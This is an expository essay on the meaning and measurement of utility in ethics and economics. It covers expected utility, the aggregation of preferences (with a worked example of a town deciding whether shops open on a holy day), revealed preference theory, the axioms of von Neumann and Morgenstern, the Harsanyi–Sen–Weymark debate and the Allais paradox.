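# What Counts as Utility: Measuring It and Deciding Which Preferences to Aggregate

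## What does "utility" mean in ethics, and what has to be decided about it?

In ethics and economics, utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for someone, or of where it ranks in their preferences. The idea is most closely associated with utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, summarizes as the principle that people ought to produce as much good as they can. Jeremy Bentham first stated the doctrine clearly in the eighteenth century. Broome divides the older version into four claims: the right act is the one with the best consequences; consequences are good insofar as they are good for people (nearly all utilitarians now add animals); the collective good of people is the sum of their individual wellbeing; and a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. Few modern authors fully accept all four, and many disagree with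 Bentham about pleasure.

Whatever replaces pleasure as the definition of utility has to work in utilitarian calculations. A utilitarian multiplies utilities by probabilities when outcomes are uncertain, and adds utilities together when a choice affects many people. Both operations need numbers, and it is not obvious how to get them.

### Expected utility

Most acts could turn out in more than one way. To find the expected utility of an act, one lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and sums the results:

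EU(A) = p₁ × U(o₁) + p₂ × U(o₂) + … + pₙ × U(oₙ)

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of act A, U(o₁) is the utility of o₁, and p₁ is the probability of o₁ if the person does A. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. This is still the orthodox theory of how people ought to choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, though people often depart from the rule in practice.

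The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker leaves it at home, getting wet has a utility of 0 and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the walker takes it, the outcome in any weather is being dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5. The walker should therefore take the umbrella, since doing so has the higher expected utility.

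If the utilities are instead 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for dry and free, the order of the three outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. This kind of reasoning therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. The zero point and the size of the unit don't matter, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which act has the highest expected utility. Economists call a scale of this sort cardinal, and one that gives only a ranking ordinal.

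### The sum over persons

Nothing in the umbrella case requires a second person. Utilitarians go from one person to many by adding. If u₁ is the utility of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and so on through a population of n people, the value of a state of affairs is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

When the outcome is uncertain, the two calculations combine. An act with an even chance of producing a total of 100 or 40 has an expected total of 70, and it ranks above any act with a lower expected total.

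In *The Principle of Utility* (1789), Bentham set out a procedure for adding up pleasures and pains. For each person whose interests an act affects, one values the pleasures and pains it produces at first, then those that follow from them, and strikes a balance. One then adds up everyone's balances. The value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, Bentham also counted the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not, and the number of people affected. He did not expect anyone to go through all this before every moral judgement or vote on a law, but he thought it should be kept in view as a standard, and that an actual process of decision was more exact the closer it came to this one.

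Total utility doesn't depend on how the utility is distributed. Two people with 5 units each have the same total as two people with 9 and 1. Some economists and philosophers dislike this, and Broome describes their usual remedy, which is to transform each person's wellbeing before adding, so that a gain to someone badly off adds more to the total than an equal gain to someone well off. This method still needs a figure for each person's wellbeing, so we still have to decide what the figures measure.

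### Two meanings of one word

In ordinary English, utility means usefulness, and Broome (1991), in *Utility*, points out that Bentham started from this meaning and narrowed it. For Bentham, utility was the property in an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and he thought these were all equivalent for his purposes. Later writers used the word for the good itself rather than the tendency to produce it, so a person's utility came to mean their pleasure or, more loosely, whatever is good for them. Utilitarians need this later sense when they add up different people's utility.

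Modern economics and decision theory mostly use the word for something else. In that usage utility is a number that represents preferences: one thing has more utility for a person than another if, and only if, the person prefers it. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 7 and 0. Someone whose preferences are consistent enough to represent in this way maximises utility by definition, whatever the preferences are for. (This is also what lies behind the complaint that "maximise utility" is an empty instruction.)

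Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and they explained preferences by how much pleasure each option offered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts accurately, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Preference then became the basic notion. When later theorists brought back utilities with meaningful differences between them, they kept the name and much of the mathematics, but they built the numbers from preferences instead of amounts of pleasure.

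Cases where the two meanings diverge are easy to find. A parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die. The utility that represents the parent's preferences is then higher for the sacrifice, but it would be odd to conclude that the sacrifice makes the parent's own life go better. In an example of Broome's, you prefer that your children prosper after your death. If they do, your preference is satisfied, but you feel no satisfaction because you are dead. Psychologists have run into the same ambiguity. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a choice, from "experienced utility", how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, which is close to what Bentham meant by utility.

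Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks the double usage of "utility" has done damage, first in economics and more recently in philosophy, and would like people to stop using the word for a person's good. People can otherwise argue that a person maximises utility, that utility is the person's good, and that the person therefore does what is best for himself or herself. The argument looks like a truism, but its conclusion follows only if a thing is better for a person exactly when that person prefers it. Many economists assume this, and they might be right, but it is a substantive claim about what is good for people, and no definition of "utility" can establish it. Using the word "welfare" for how well a person's life goes for that person avoids the confusion.

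### What welfare consists in

Adding up welfare requires some idea of what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, a classification that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick raised a lasting objection by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

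Desire theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants. The experience machine is not a problem for this view, since a person who wants to write a great novel does not satisfy that desire by hallucinating that they have. But people want things out of ignorance or anger, so most defenders of the view count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully.

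According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, but not because people want or enjoy them. Critics call this élitist, because it means something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it.

Most of the difficulty in deciding which preferences to aggregate comes from the second of these views, or from theories that count preferences directly without relying on an account of welfare. People have preferences about many things, including how other people live.

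### Preferences about other people

In The New York Review of Books in February 1976, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences, a distinction that has organised much of the later debate. A personal preference is about what one does or gets oneself, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin's example is a community that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Those who want to swim have a personal preference for the pool. Others never swim but have an external preference for it. Some of them admire athletes, which makes their preference altruistic, and others think the theatre is immoral and ought to be repressed.

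External preferences of that last kind are moralistic, meaning that they rest on moral, religious or traditional disapproval, or on disgust. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, defines moralistic goals slightly differently, as those that people try to impose on others regardless of the others' true interests. The definition used here depends only on where the preference comes from, so someone who disapproves of the theatre but has no wish to close it could hold a moralistic preference under this definition but not under Baron's.

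A single person can hold preferences of several kinds, and they are sometimes hard to separate. Dworkin mentions a white law student of the segregation era who wants white classmates. This preference looks personal because it concerns the student's own company, but it often depends on contempt for black people as a group. An entry on preference in the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, which BLTC Research reproduces, notes that critics have doubted whether anyone can draw a clear line between the kinds. The definitions are still useful for the many clear cases. Dworkin used them to argue that a utilitarian who counts external preferences no longer treats people as equals.

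### A town and its holy day

Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide whether shops may open on a holy day. Thirty residents would like to shop or trade that day, and each gains 2.5 units of utility if the shops open. The other seventy lose 2 units each: 0.5 from noise and traffic, 0.5 from distress at knowing that the shops are open, and 1 because they think opening is wrong and would prefer that it not happen, though this part of their objection causes them no unpleasant feeling.

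| Residents | Effect of opening the shops | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Shopping or trading | +2.5 | +75 |
| 70 | Noise and traffic | −0.5 | −35 |
| The same 70 | Distress at knowing the shops are open | −0.5 | −35 |
| The same 70 | Disapproval without distress | −1 | −70 |
| All 100 | Everything counted | | −65 |

With everything counted, opening the shops yields 75 − 140 = −65. Keeping them closed changes nothing and scores 0, so they stay closed. The seventy would also have won a vote, but summing utility can favor a minority with stronger preferences. If the thirty had each gained 5 units, their total of 150 would have outweighed the 140 on the other side, and the shops would have opened.

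The total of −65 is valid only if a unit for one resident is worth the same as a unit for another. If the numbers represent preferences, nothing so far justifies treating the units as equal. The unit on each person's scale is arbitrary, so one could double all the figures for the thirty without misdescribing any of their preferences, and the total would become 150 − 140 = +10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares assuming that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10 to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. Broome reports that this difficulty has led a great many economists to abandon utilitarianism.

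Even with a common scale, the town would have to decide what to include in the sum. The objection to noise is personal. The seventy really feel the distress, though it comes from a moralistic preference about what their neighbours do. The remaining disapproval is only a moralistic preference. A hedonist has no reason to count it, since nobody feels it. Someone who counts every preference has to include it, because the seventy do want the shops shut. On an objective list theory, the answer depends on whether living in a town that keeps its holy day is good for people. If the town excludes the disapproval, the sum narrowly favours opening.

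## Is "maximise utility" an empty instruction?

Suppose the town lets its shops open on the holy day, and one trader decides to open. An economist who treats utility as a number that represents preferences will say that opening had more utility for the trader than staying shut. If the trader had stayed shut, the economist would have said the opposite. But if nothing the trader does could count against the claim that people maximise utility, the claim gives us no information about the trader. Telling the trader to maximise utility doesn't help either, because any decision would count as doing so.

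The objection combines this sense of utility with the definition of preference under which a person prefers x to y if they choose x when y is available. With both definitions in place, "people choose the option with the most utility" means "people choose the option they choose".

### Samuelson, Robinson and Sen

The definition of preference as choice goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to start afresh by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable choices alone, but could derive only some of them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest by adding a stronger condition on choices, and showed that anyone whose purchases meet it buys as if maximising some utility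 function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite record of purchases. The programme, which became known as revealed preference theory, was meant to get rid of utility but ended up providing ways to calculate it.

Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist, complained in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that utility was "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Utility is the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and our evidence for this quality is that people want to buy them. Samuelson's approach avoids this circle by dropping the quality and defining preference by what people buy. But then "he bought bread because he preferred it" means that he bought bread because he bought bread. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, calls this the "no self-explanation objection".

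In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen described an ambiguity that can make the empty claim look substantial. He thought that the normal use of "preference" lets economists equate it with being better off, but that it is also "not quite unnatural" to define "preferred" as "chosen". Someone who uses both senses at once can draw a conclusion about a person's welfare from what that person chose, the kind of slip Broome blamed on the word "utility". *Utility as Economic Meaning* (Meinard and Gharbi, 2018) uses subscripts to distinguish the two senses.

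*Private and Public Preferences* gives an example of the ambiguity. Someone who joins a riot against the government reveals a preference for rioting over not rioting, which is a truism. It doesn't follow that the person wants a change of government. They may just think it dangerous not to join.

### Maurice's holidays

Economists answer the charge of emptiness by arguing that people can choose inconsistently, and that no utility function fits inconsistent choices. For example, preferences should be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), showed that this requirement is easy to evade. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument.

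Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering. These preferences go round in a circle, and no three numbers can represent them. Maurice has an explanation, though. Staying at home looks cowardly if he has just turned down a mountain, and it doesn't if he has just turned down Rome. He therefore sees four outcomes where we saw three, and ranks them like this:

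1. staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering

Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 now fit all his choices.

Sometimes this kind of redescription is clearly right. Sen imagined a guest who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but who takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one, because the host will get whichever is left. The guest is being polite, which isn't irrational. But the same method can excuse any choice. If we describe every outcome partly by what the person turned down, Maurice's three choices involve six different outcomes, none of which appears in more than one choice, so his choices couldn't form a circle whatever he picked. Transitivity then rules nothing out, which Mamou calls the "emptiness problem".

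Broome's remedy is to limit which differences count. Two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between them when nothing about them would justify a preference. Either way, Maurice's consistency depends on whether looking cowardly is a good enough reason to distinguish one stay at home from another. If his only reason were that the brochure for Rome was blue, we would treat the two stays as the same outcome, or require him to be indifferent between them, and he would be inconsistent.

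This remedy is awkward for anyone who agrees with David Hume that reason can't condemn a preference taken by itself. Humeans think preferences are irrational only when they conflict with one another or rest on false beliefs, but both of Broome's rules forbid some preferences outright. Broome concluded that Humeans have to allow any pattern of choices.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue them by also asking whether Maurice would rather go mountaineering or stay at home having turned down Rome. Nobody could face that choice, but if Maurice would rather stay at home, what he turned down evidently matters to him. Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong answer for another traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would still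 choose the mountain in Dreier's comparison, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

In Mamou's view, we can't use decision theory to decide which descriptions of a choice are legitimate, because it assumes that the description already includes everything that matters to the person. That seems right, but we can often check a description in other ways. If Maurice is worried about looking cowardly, he should worry less when nobody will know what he turned down. If he makes the same three choices in secret, he needs a new explanation, and after two or three of those it would be fair to conclude that his preferences are circular.

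### Rewriting moral theories

Moral philosophers can do something similar to whole theories. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if it has the best outcome. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Dreier's recipe for turning other moral theories into consequentialist ones, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If it is wrong to break promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it is always wrong, a broken promise counts as worse than any amount of other bad consequences. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that this works for every plausible theory.

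The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to the view that people ought to keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The consequentialist version ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which the agent breaks one. It gives the same verdict on every act but for a different reason. Lying, for example, is now wrong because its outcome ranks lower.

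Most people think Abe should not break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, but two broken promises are presumably worse than one. Consequentialists who want to agree with most people usually give Abe his own ranking of outcomes, in which his breaking a promise is worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs.

If every moral theory could be rewritten like this, Brown says, then "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" would tell us only that an act is right if and only if it is right. He argues that some theories can't be. He is generous to the other side, and lets them define "the good" as whatever it is that we ought to maximise, much as eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for whatever substance burning things give off. There turned out to be no such substance, and in the same way there may be nothing that fits the definition of "the good". Brown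 breaks consequentialism down into three conditions and argues that some familiar kinds of moral theory violate each of them:

- Agent neutrality means that everyone has the same ranking of outcomes, so Abe can't have his own.
- "No moral dilemmas" means that people always have at least one permissible option.
- Dominance has to do with whether a theory's verdicts in different situations can all come from a single ranking.

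Other philosophers dispute these limits. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* describes five ways to build a consequentialist equivalent of a theory that allows dilemmas. According to *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, consequentialists can tell Abe to keep his promise without giving up agent neutrality.

We can answer the question about utility without settling this dispute. Even if every moral theory fits the general form, each particular ranking still forbids particular acts. A ranking built on the Ten Commandments forbids a lie that a ranking by total pleasure might require. Brown quotes Peter Railton's remark that adopting consequentialism doesn't commit anyone to a particular morality "unless one says what the good is". "Maximise utility" is similarly incomplete until someone says what counts as utility.

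### Breaking the rules of consistency

One way to give utility some content is to fix the descriptions of the options before anyone chooses, and to assume that tastes stay the same for a while. A person's choices can then show that they aren't maximising any utility function. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is nicer, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is nicer. In each comparison, the other balls are equally attractive. These preferences form a cycle, so if the person really chooses this way and only the boxes matter, they aren't maximising utility.

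Advice to keep preferences consistent can also be useful. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. The collector starts with A, swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original stamp and 30 cents less. This argument, known as the money pump, works only if the collector will always pay something for a preferred stamp, whatever has happened before. It also works only if the collector doesn't enjoy swapping stamps, because the enjoyment might be worth 30 cents.

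The advice gives little guidance, however. Hausman (2023) observes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that people who consistently seek pain and suffering can satisfy the axioms as easily as people who consistently pursue their own interests. The axioms for choices between gambles, covered in a later section, are more demanding, but they don't specify what anyone should want either.

### Is a preference more than a pattern of choices?

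Hausman thinks preferences are states of mind. On this view, to prefer x to y is to rank x higher, taking into account everything one considers relevant, including moral commitments. This differs from both senses Sen described. Someone can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while correctly believing that a Democratic Senate would be better for them personally, so preferring something is not the same as expecting to benefit from it.

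Preferring an option is also different from choosing it, because choices depend on beliefs too. Hausman borrows an example from Francesco Guala in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better, but wrongly thinks it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. We could check a claim about Tony's utility by telling him that Vesuvio is open. If he still goes to Bella Napoli, and nothing else has changed, he probably didn't prefer Vesuvio.

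People also have preferences about things they don't get to choose. Hausman mentions elections, where people vote as they do because of who they want to win, although no single voter chooses the winner. Similarly, in the holy day case, the seventy residents who object want other people to keep their shops shut, which none of them can choose alone. If preferences were only choices, it would be hard to say that these residents had this preference, or to account for external preferences in general.

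Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) responds to these criticisms by accepting a "limited mentalism", in which economists describe people's options in a way that fits what those people believe. On this view, Tony chose from a list that didn't include Vesuvio, so his preferences can still be a matter of what he chooses. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent would then no longer have made the same choice, and that nobody could tell this from watching them.

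*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) also argues that the mental view has its own problems. Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting that day and wants to stay calm. To treat these choices as consistent, an economist has to describe the outcomes in detail, including the taste, the caffeine, the meeting and perhaps how much milk is left. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards all these detailed combinations, especially when they choose without much reflection. They have simpler wants, such as staying calm, and we can infer these from the pattern of their choices. Defining preferences by choices also lets economists use the same theory for habits and impulses, and even for rats and pigeons.

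This still leaves the complaint that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices in it. Thoma cites the economist Ian Little's 1949 answer that a map of England explains the terrain, even though it contains nothing except information about the terrain. Vredenburgh argues that explanations can work by unifying many facts, without naming a cause.

Hausman is more convincing about beliefs, since Thoma's reply already requires economists to know what Tony is thinking. Thoma's point about generality is weaker than it looks because, as Beck argues, one can define a mental state by what it does without specifying what kind of process produces it. But utility claims can be wrong on either view. An economist who has studied Thoma's mornings should predict tea before the next important meeting, but Thoma might have coffee. The prediction is useful only if the economist doesn't then add a new detail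 to the description to make the coffee fit.

### Being wrong about someone's good

A person can be consistent and still choose badly. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers B because he thinks it is the best, when it would do almost nothing for him. If utility represents Ron's actual preferences, B has more utility. Harsanyi thinks that in ethics and welfare economics, utility should represent informed preferences. A then has more utility, because Ron would prefer it if he knew the medical facts.

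If utility depends on informed preferences, a clinical trial could show that a claim about Ron's utility is false, even though he chose B freely and would choose it again. "Maximise your utility" is also reasonable advice for him, since it means he should find out more about the medicines. However, nobody can observe informed preferences directly (Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs), so it would be easy to credit Ron with whatever preferences suit an argument. The obvious safeguard is to give him the facts and ask which medicine he prefers.

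Other theories of welfare allow for other mistakes. A hedonist who says that a treatment has high utility is wrong if it makes the patient miserable, and patients' reports of their feelings are evidence of this. Showing that an objective-list theorist is mistaken would require an argument that something on the list isn't good for people, and observation alone couldn't provide one.

### When the instruction is empty

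"Maximise utility" is an empty instruction if we define utility as whatever a person's choices maximise and are free to redescribe the options afterwards. Any choice would then count as maximising the person's own utility, so there would be no point in telling them to do it. The instruction is not empty if we fix the descriptions in advance, or if utility depends on something besides the choice, such as a state of mind or what is good for the person.

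The objection that "maximise utility" is empty also fails when one person acts on behalf of others. Even if the residents' choices define their utility, the town council's choices don't, so the council could fail to maximise it by closing the shops when all 100 residents would have chosen to open them. But the instruction leaves too much undecided for a council. One council could count the disapproval of the seventy and keep the shops shut, another could leave it out and open them, and both could say that they had maximised utility.

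## Can choices show how strongly a person wants something?

The calculation for the holy day gave each shopper a gain of 2.5 units and each objector a loss of 2. Nobody could get these figures just by watching the residents choose. A trader who opens when the town allows it prefers opening to staying shut, but this choice doesn't show how strongly, and more choices of this kind would only add to the ranking. The usual way to measure the strength of preferences is to offer people gambles and see what risks they will take to get what they want.

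### The standard gamble

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. Suppose you like bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. We assign the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. You then choose between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives you a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. Suppose you take the gamble if p is 0.95 but keep the strawberry if p is 0.3. At some probability in between, say 0.7, you don't mind which you get. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the strawberry also has a utility of 0.7. Economists call this procedure the standard gamble.

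Suppose the same procedure gives 0.4 for an apple. To you, a strawberry is as good as a 70% chance of a banana, and an apple is as good as a 40% chance of one. We can therefore predict that you will find an even chance of a strawberry or an apple as good as a 55% chance of a banana, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. If you would rather have a 50% chance of a banana than this gamble, the numbers don't fit your preferences.

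The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as on any cardinal scale. If we give the coconut 20 and the banana 70 instead, the strawberry gets 20 + 0.7 × 50 = 55 and the apple gets 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40, and the predictions stay the same. On both scales, the step from apple to strawberry is as big as the step from strawberry to banana. But we can't say that a strawberry is 1.75 times as good as an apple, because on the new scale the ratio is 1.375. We also can't square the original numbers, because the strawberry would then get 0.49, while the gamble you consider equally good would still have an expected utility of 0.7.

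The scale also extends past its endpoints. If a banana for certain is as good to you as an 80% chance of grapes and a 20% chance of a coconut, then grapes have a utility of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 on the original scale.

### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when a person's preferences allow this kind of measurement. They worked with lotteries, meaning any options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, presents a version of their theory with five axioms:

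- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** the person's rankings don't go round in a circle, as Maurice's seemed to.
- **Continuity:** if B is better than C and worse than A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when we add the same chance of C to both.
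- **Reduction of compound lotteries:** only the final probabilities matter. A prize for three heads in a row is as good as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight.

The theorem is that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can give each outcome a utility such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Any two sets of utilities that do this differ only in their zero point and unit. In the fruit example, continuity guarantees that you have a point of indifference. Independence lets us replace the strawberry with an equivalent gamble, and reduction lets us work out the overall chance of a banana.

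Most of these axioms have critics. The mathematician Robert Aumann doubted completeness because a person may be unable to reach an "honest" decision about some extremely hypothetical lotteries. Continuity implies that you would accept some small chance of death in a gamble that otherwise pays £10. Many people say they wouldn't, but Stefánsson points out that the same people would presumably take such a risk by crossing a street to pick up a £10 note. Reduction rules out liking or disliking gambling itself.

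### Ramsey's method

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the person knows the probabilities. Often people have only their own estimates, so their choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want, as Tony's choice of pizzeria did.

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure belief and desire together. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose you prefer bananas to coconuts, but don't mind whether you get a banana if the proposition is true and a coconut if it is false, or the other way round. You must then think the proposition is as likely to be true as false, so we can use it as a fair coin. If we set the utility of the banana at 1 and the coconut at 0, anything you value as much as an even bet between them has a utility of 0.5, and we can fill in the rest of the scale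 by finding more halfway points. We can then use these utilities to measure beliefs. If a strawberry has a utility of 0.7, and you value it as much as a bet that gives you a banana if the local football team wins its next match and a coconut if it doesn't, your degree of belief in a win is 0.7.

Ramsey gave no full proof, and according to Stefánsson his result had far less influence in economics than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, though Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey later continued the project. The method also requires us to know which propositions a person is neutral about before we measure anything. The objectors are not neutral about "The baker will open on the holy day", so their attitude to a bet on it would depend on their disapproval as well as their beliefs.

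### Harsanyi's lottery ticket

Even if your choices among fruit are consistent, it isn't obvious what the 0.7 measures. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes two views. On one, utilities only redescribe how a person ranks gambles. On the other, the strength of a preference is a real psychological fact, and the ranking is evidence of it.

Harsanyi's position is closer to the second. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), he imagines a Mr X who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The ticket returns $1 on average. The prize is 200 times the stake, but for the purchase to make sense, winning must matter to Mr X at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5. Harsanyi suggests that Mr X may badly need the $1,000 for a deposit on a car, and can lose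 $5 without risking his food or rent.

In a more serious case, a person risks their life to get a university education, for example by escaping from a government that excluded them from one. Harsanyi takes this as a reasonably sure sign that the education matters a great deal to them, and sees nothing wrong with giving them high priority for help. He was answering critics, including John Rawls, who thought attitudes to gambling have no moral significance.

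The student's case is persuasive, partly because it would be strange to flee a dictatorship just to enjoy the risk. Mr X is a weaker example. He might enjoy lotteries, in which case he violates the reduction axiom and the theorem doesn't apply to him. He might also think his chances are better than 1 in 1,000, and then his purchase is poor evidence of how much he wants the money.

### Strength of desire or attitude to risk?

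Amartya Sen and later the economist John Weymark raised an objection that applies even to someone who satisfies every axiom and has accurate beliefs. It arose in a dispute about Harsanyi's theorem on adding up different people's utilities, but part of the objection concerns a single person's utility scale.

The strawberry's utility of 0.7 could arise in different ways. On a welfare scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1, the strawberry might be at 0.7 and you might be neutral about risk. Or it might be at 0.49 and you might be cautious, valuing each level of welfare at its square root. Since √0.49 = 0.7, both accounts give the strawberry the same utility. They predict the same choice in every possible gamble, so no choice between gambles could tell us which is right.

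Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, argues that if we square a person's utilities, or transform them in any other way that keeps their order, the new numbers still represent the person's preferences, as long as we change the rule for evaluating gambles to match. Broome had replied that a full description of someone's preferences includes an operation for mixing options as well as a ranking, and that this operation makes the gaps between utilities meaningful. Weymark shows that his objection also applies to this fuller description. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, who build on Harsanyi's approach, agree that a person's attitude to risk can also be recovered from the transformed numbers.

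Harsanyi never really answered this. He accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because Sen would use von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities to choose policies but wouldn't call them welfare. Greaves gives Harsanyi a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She compares welfare to the size of cubic packages. We can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to stipulate that equal gaps in vNM utility are equal gaps in welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar comparison with temperature, which people could originally only rank from colder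 to hotter.

But other ways of measuring how strongly a person wants something can give different answers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the time trade-off, which health economists use. If two years with an illness are as good for a patient as one year in good health, a year with the illness is worth 0.5. The same patient might refuse any operation to cure it with more than a 10% risk of death, which would put life with the illness at 0.9 on a standard gamble. The time trade-off has its own questionable assumption, that welfare simply adds up over the years. Another method is to ask people to compare changes. If you think that swapping a coconut for a strawberry is as big an improvement as swapping a strawberry for a banana, the strawberry gets 0.5, whatever risks you would take to get a banana.

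Identifying utility with welfare also implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is always exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Broome considers this implausible at first sight. Greaves may be right that Harsanyi made no mistake, but her argument shows only that we may use the gamble scale, not that it is better than the others. Cautious people will get high numbers for middling outcomes on this scale, so it would be rash to conclude from the numbers alone that they want those outcomes badly.

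### Allais and the certain million

All this assumes that people satisfy the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais designed a pair of choices in 1953 to show that they often don't. In a common dollar version, the first choice is between:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

The second choice is between:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
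- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1, winning nothing a utility of 0, and $1 million a utility of u. Choosing A over B means that u is greater than 0.89u + 0.10, so u must be more than about 0.91. Choosing D over C means that 0.10 is greater than 0.11u, so u must be less than about 0.91. No value of u fits both choices, so anyone measuring how much someone who makes both choices values $1 million would get a different answer depending on which question they asked.

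In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported testing a version with smaller prizes on 72 people. In the first problem, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The choices were hypothetical, but they followed the pattern Allais predicted.

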